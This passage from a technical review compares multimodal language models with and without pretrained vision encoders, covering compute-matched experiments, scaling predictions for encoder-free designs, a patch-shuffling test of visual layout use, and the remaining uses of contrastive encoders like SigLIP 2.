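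The researchers trained all the main models on the same sources, using 224-by-224-pixel images and a mixture of 70% text-only and 30% image-text sequences. The language models had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and the encoder had 0.4 billion. After instruction-tuning the models on higher-resolution images, the researchers averaged each model's scores from 16 visual question-answering tests.

To test whether vision parameters have to come before the language model, they moved them inside it. In selected layers, visual tokens pass through an extra branch alongside the network that all tokens share:

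h′ = h + F(h) + m · ΔF(h)

F is the shared feed-forward network and ΔF is the extra one (the formula leaves out a normalisation step). The switch m is 1 for a visual token and 0 for a word, so all tokens pass through F, but only visual tokens also pass through ΔF. As with Flamingo's gated layers, the extra branch has no effect on the first training step.

These are results for the smaller language model at equal lifetime compute:

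| Where the extra 0.4 billion parameters go | Visual questions | Of which text and charts | Text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from-scratch encoder | 44.4% | 38.2% | 49.7% |
| Nowhere (encoder-free) | 39.0% | 25.2% | 50.7% |
| Wider shared layers | 38.6% | 29.3% | 51.3% |
| More shared layers | 38.7% | 26.3% | 51.2% |
| Vision-only branches in layers 1–8 | 45.0% | 36.0% | 50.4% |
| Vision-only branches in layers 21–28 | 35.1% | 23.3% | 49.8% |
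| The same branches in layers 1–8, used by all tokens | 42.3% | 30.8% | 51.2% |

Making the language model larger didn't help with images. Reserving the same number of parameters for visual tokens added 6 points, but only when those parameters were in the early layers, where the tokens are still close to raw pixels. Spreading them over the whole model gave no more than 39.4%. The encoder can therefore be built into the language model, provided that its parameters are in the early layers and are not shared with text.

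This arrangement can also answer sooner, because no separate network has to finish before the language model starts. A plain encoder-free model is even faster, but less accurate.

Brown and colleagues give two reasons why Shukor and colleagues might have missed the encoder's advantage. First, the encoder's learning rate, which controls the size of its weight updates, may have been too small. Second, Shukor and colleagues averaged the losses on plain text, on documents that mix text and images, and on captions. If an encoder lowers the caption loss by 0.06 and leaves the other two unchanged, the average falls by only 0.02, which is easy to overlook. When Brown and colleagues measured the loss on captions of unseen images separately, the encoder's advantage appeared and matched the results on visual questions.

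The study is less conclusive about the patch projection itself. A four-layer network of the kind used in Inkling scored 35.9% on small images, well below the encoder, but matched the encoder when it compressed 640-by-640-pixel images into the same number of tokens. Some of the disadvantage of encoder-free models may therefore depend on image size.

### A free pretrained encoder

Developers can download a pretrained encoder, so a comparison need not always count the compute used to train it. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated theirs without counting encoder pretraining. Longer pretraining raised a contrastive encoder's ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear classifier, from 80.4% to 84.4%, but it did not improve the finished chat model. The chat model answered visual questions best with the encoder that had the shortest pretraining, and it did just as well with an encoder trained from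 scratch.

This result may surprise anyone who chooses an encoder by its ImageNet score. A classifier needs features that separate categories, while a chat model also needs features that capture small print and exact positions. Training the encoder with the language model can teach it to preserve those details, whatever it learned before.

The researchers also started from a language model already trained on a trillion text tokens, as many developers do. The pretrained contrastive encoder then did worse than the one trained from scratch, mainly on text in images, charts and questions about visual detail. The researchers suggest that a new encoder can adapt to the language model from its first update, whereas the contrastive encoder has to unlearn some of what it learned in pretraining.

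These results don't rule out a benefit from encoders such as SigLIP 2. Brown and colleagues pretrained their encoders on the same images they used later, while a released encoder has already learned from billions of others. Their language models also had at most 6.4 billion parameters. Kimi K3 suggests that training from scratch works at a much larger scale, but its developers had far more image data than most.

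### Will encoder-free models catch up?

In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues at Tencent (2026) asked whether enough training would close the gap between models with and without a pretrained image encoder. They trained two versions of a language model at each of 11 sizes, the largest with 44 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token. One version used a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, which they continued to train, and the other projected image patches directly into the language model.

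For each compute budget C, they looked for the best balance between the model's size and the number of training tokens. They measured size by M, the operations needed per token, and found that the best choice follows

M ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ C¹⁻ᵃ

where D is the number of tokens. On text, a was about 0.42 for both designs. On image-text data, it was 0.46 with an encoder and 0.57 without one. When the budget grows tenfold, the best encoder-free model should become about 3.7 times as large, compared with 2.9 times for a model with an encoder. An LLM that also has to do the encoder's work evidently needs more capacity.

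At every compute budget Chen and colleagues tried, the encoder-free models had a higher loss on image-text data. At the largest budget, they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. But their loss fell faster as compute grew. Extending the fitted curves, Chen and colleagues predict that the two designs will reach equal loss at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 1.2 × 10²² if the models train on five times as many tokens as is optimal. Kimi K2.5 used roughly 10²⁵ operations, nearly a thousand times the larger estimate.

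Brown and colleagues had models in that range, and theirs had not caught up. These are the visual question-answering scores for language models with 6.4 billion parameters:

| Lifetime compute, operations | From-scratch encoder | Encoder-free |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 × 10²¹ | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| 7.8 × 10²¹ | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| 1.56 × 10²² | 52.8% | 47.5% |

The gap stayed between 5 and 6 points. Brown and colleagues estimate that encoder-free models of all sizes need about three times as much compute to match models with an encoder.

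The kind of image data could explain much of the conflict. Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up first on science and maths figures, where the difficulty is mostly in the language and reasoning, and then on charts. They expect this to take much longer for captions, scanned text and screenshots. Brown and colleagues trained on captioned web images, one of the slow cases. The two studies also used different measures and types of language model, so the crossover remains a prediction about an average, and a poor guide for developers whose models need to read documents.

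### How a language model learns to see

Chen and colleagues also found that the training loss on image-text data fell smoothly with an encoder, but without one it fell slowly for a long time and then dropped sharply. In one model, the twelfth layer's share of attention on visual tokens rose from 0.22 before the drop to 0.65 after it.

They suspect that visual learning starts slowly because the loss covers only words, so visual tokens receive a training signal only when words attend to them. At first the visual tokens carry no useful information, so words attend to them little and the visual processing barely improves. Once it becomes slightly useful, words attend to the visual tokens more, which speeds up the learning. A pretrained encoder avoids the slow phase because its features are informative from the first step.

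A falling loss can therefore be a poor sign of whether a model has learned to see. Ge and colleagues developed a way to check by scoring the same text three times: with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. If L is the loss in each case,

global information = L_grey − L_shuffled

layout information = L_shuffled − L_real

Shuffling the patches preserves global information, such as colours and textures. Layout information depends on where the patches are, and a model needs it to read words.

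Among small encoder-free models trained on 40 billion tokens, one with 323 million parameters reduced its loss on document images from 2.35 to 1.52 nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms. But replacing the document with a grey image never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so the model had mostly learned what text about documents usually contains.

A frozen SigLIP 2 encoder in front of the same language model made a large difference, almost all of it in layout:

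| Models tested on document images | Layout information, nats |
|---|---|
| Small encoder-free models | 0.04–0.07 |
| Small model with frozen SigLIP 2 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 12B and two other public encoder-free families | 0.53–0.76 |
| Recent public models with encoders | 0.65–0.82 |

A gain of 0.70 nats means the model assigns the correct token about twice the probability, on average. When the answer contained digits from a document, the image raised accuracy on those digits from 62% to 90% with SigLIP 2, but by only two or three points without SigLIP 2. When the image patches were shuffled, the two designs had nearly the same loss on five of the six kinds of image tested, so the encoder's advantage on those five came from the arrangement of the patches.

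Making the encoder-free models larger did not generally help, and neither did more training on documents, smaller patches, or an encoder with SigLIP 2's design but random weights. The last result seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, but an encoder without pretraining needs enough training to become useful. Ge and colleagues trained the random encoder on only 8 billion tokens, while Brown and colleagues' shortest main runs were equivalent to 56 billion.

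The figures for Gemma 4 12B and the other public models are the best evidence that an encoder-free design can learn to read. Ge and colleagues can't tell which part of the public models' training made the difference, because these models had more image data, several training stages and, in some cases, a pretrained language model.

### Does vision need more data than language?

Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch on text, video and captioned images, and concluded that vision needs much more data than language. As compute grows, language learning benefits relatively more from extra parameters, while visual learning benefits more from extra examples. Training one model on both therefore requires a compromise between model size and amount of data. A mixture-of-experts design can reduce this conflict because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can add capacity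 without a matching rise in computation per token.

This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that removing the encoder shifts the balance towards larger models, but the two groups trained their models for different tasks. Tong and colleagues' models also learn to generate images, usually from SigLIP 2's features, whereas Chen and colleagues' models only predict text about images. Predicting every part of an image could easily require more data than learning enough about it to write a caption.

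The results of Wu and colleagues fall between the two. Their encoder-free models predict only text. As the share of image-text data increased, the best balance between model size and training tokens for that data shifted modestly towards more tokens. The exponent for model size fell from 0.69 with 10 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens to 0.62 with 30, while the exponent for text stayed near 0.65. It is therefore too early to treat "vision needs more data" as a rule for all multimodal models.

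Adding visual data doesn't have to harm language performance. When Tong and colleagues added raw video to the training text, performance on ordinary text stayed the same or improved slightly. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse, which they attribute to the unusual style of the captions rather than to the images.

### Where contrastive encoders remain in use

Retrieval is the clearest case for keeping a separately pretrained image encoder, because a dual encoder can match a typed query against stored image vectors. An encoder trained only through an LLM's next-token loss has no matching text encoder, so it can't do this without further training. Embedding models built from chat models, such as EmbeddingGemma 2, now offer an alternative, but the best dual encoders are small and still perform well at zero-shot classification.

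Pretrained encoders also make sense for anyone with a small budget. LLaVA-1.5 relied on CLIP to train with little compute, and Ge and colleagues' small models could barely read text without SigLIP 2. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks SigLIP 2 encoders in the top nine places. Resolution matters a great deal even within this family. With the same language model, the largest SigLIP 2 scored 15.9% on scanned documents at 256 by 256 pixels and 24.6% at 384 by 384.

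Large developers also still use pretrained image encoders. Brown and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-VL among the models that continue to train the pretrained encoder, and Muse Glimmer 30B, an on-device model from 2026, among those that keep it frozen.

It is much harder to say what the leading closed models do. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, training data and training method from its 2023 report, and benchmark scores don't reveal these details. On MMVP, the test built from image pairs that CLIP confuses, the Kimi Team report 90.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 87.0% for Kimi K2.5, 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2.5's encoder began as SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, so a high score on this test doesn't mean a model avoided contrastive pretraining. Ge and colleagues' shuffling test would reveal more about how a model uses images, but it requires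 the probability of every token in a fixed text, which outsiders can usually obtain only from models they can run themselves.
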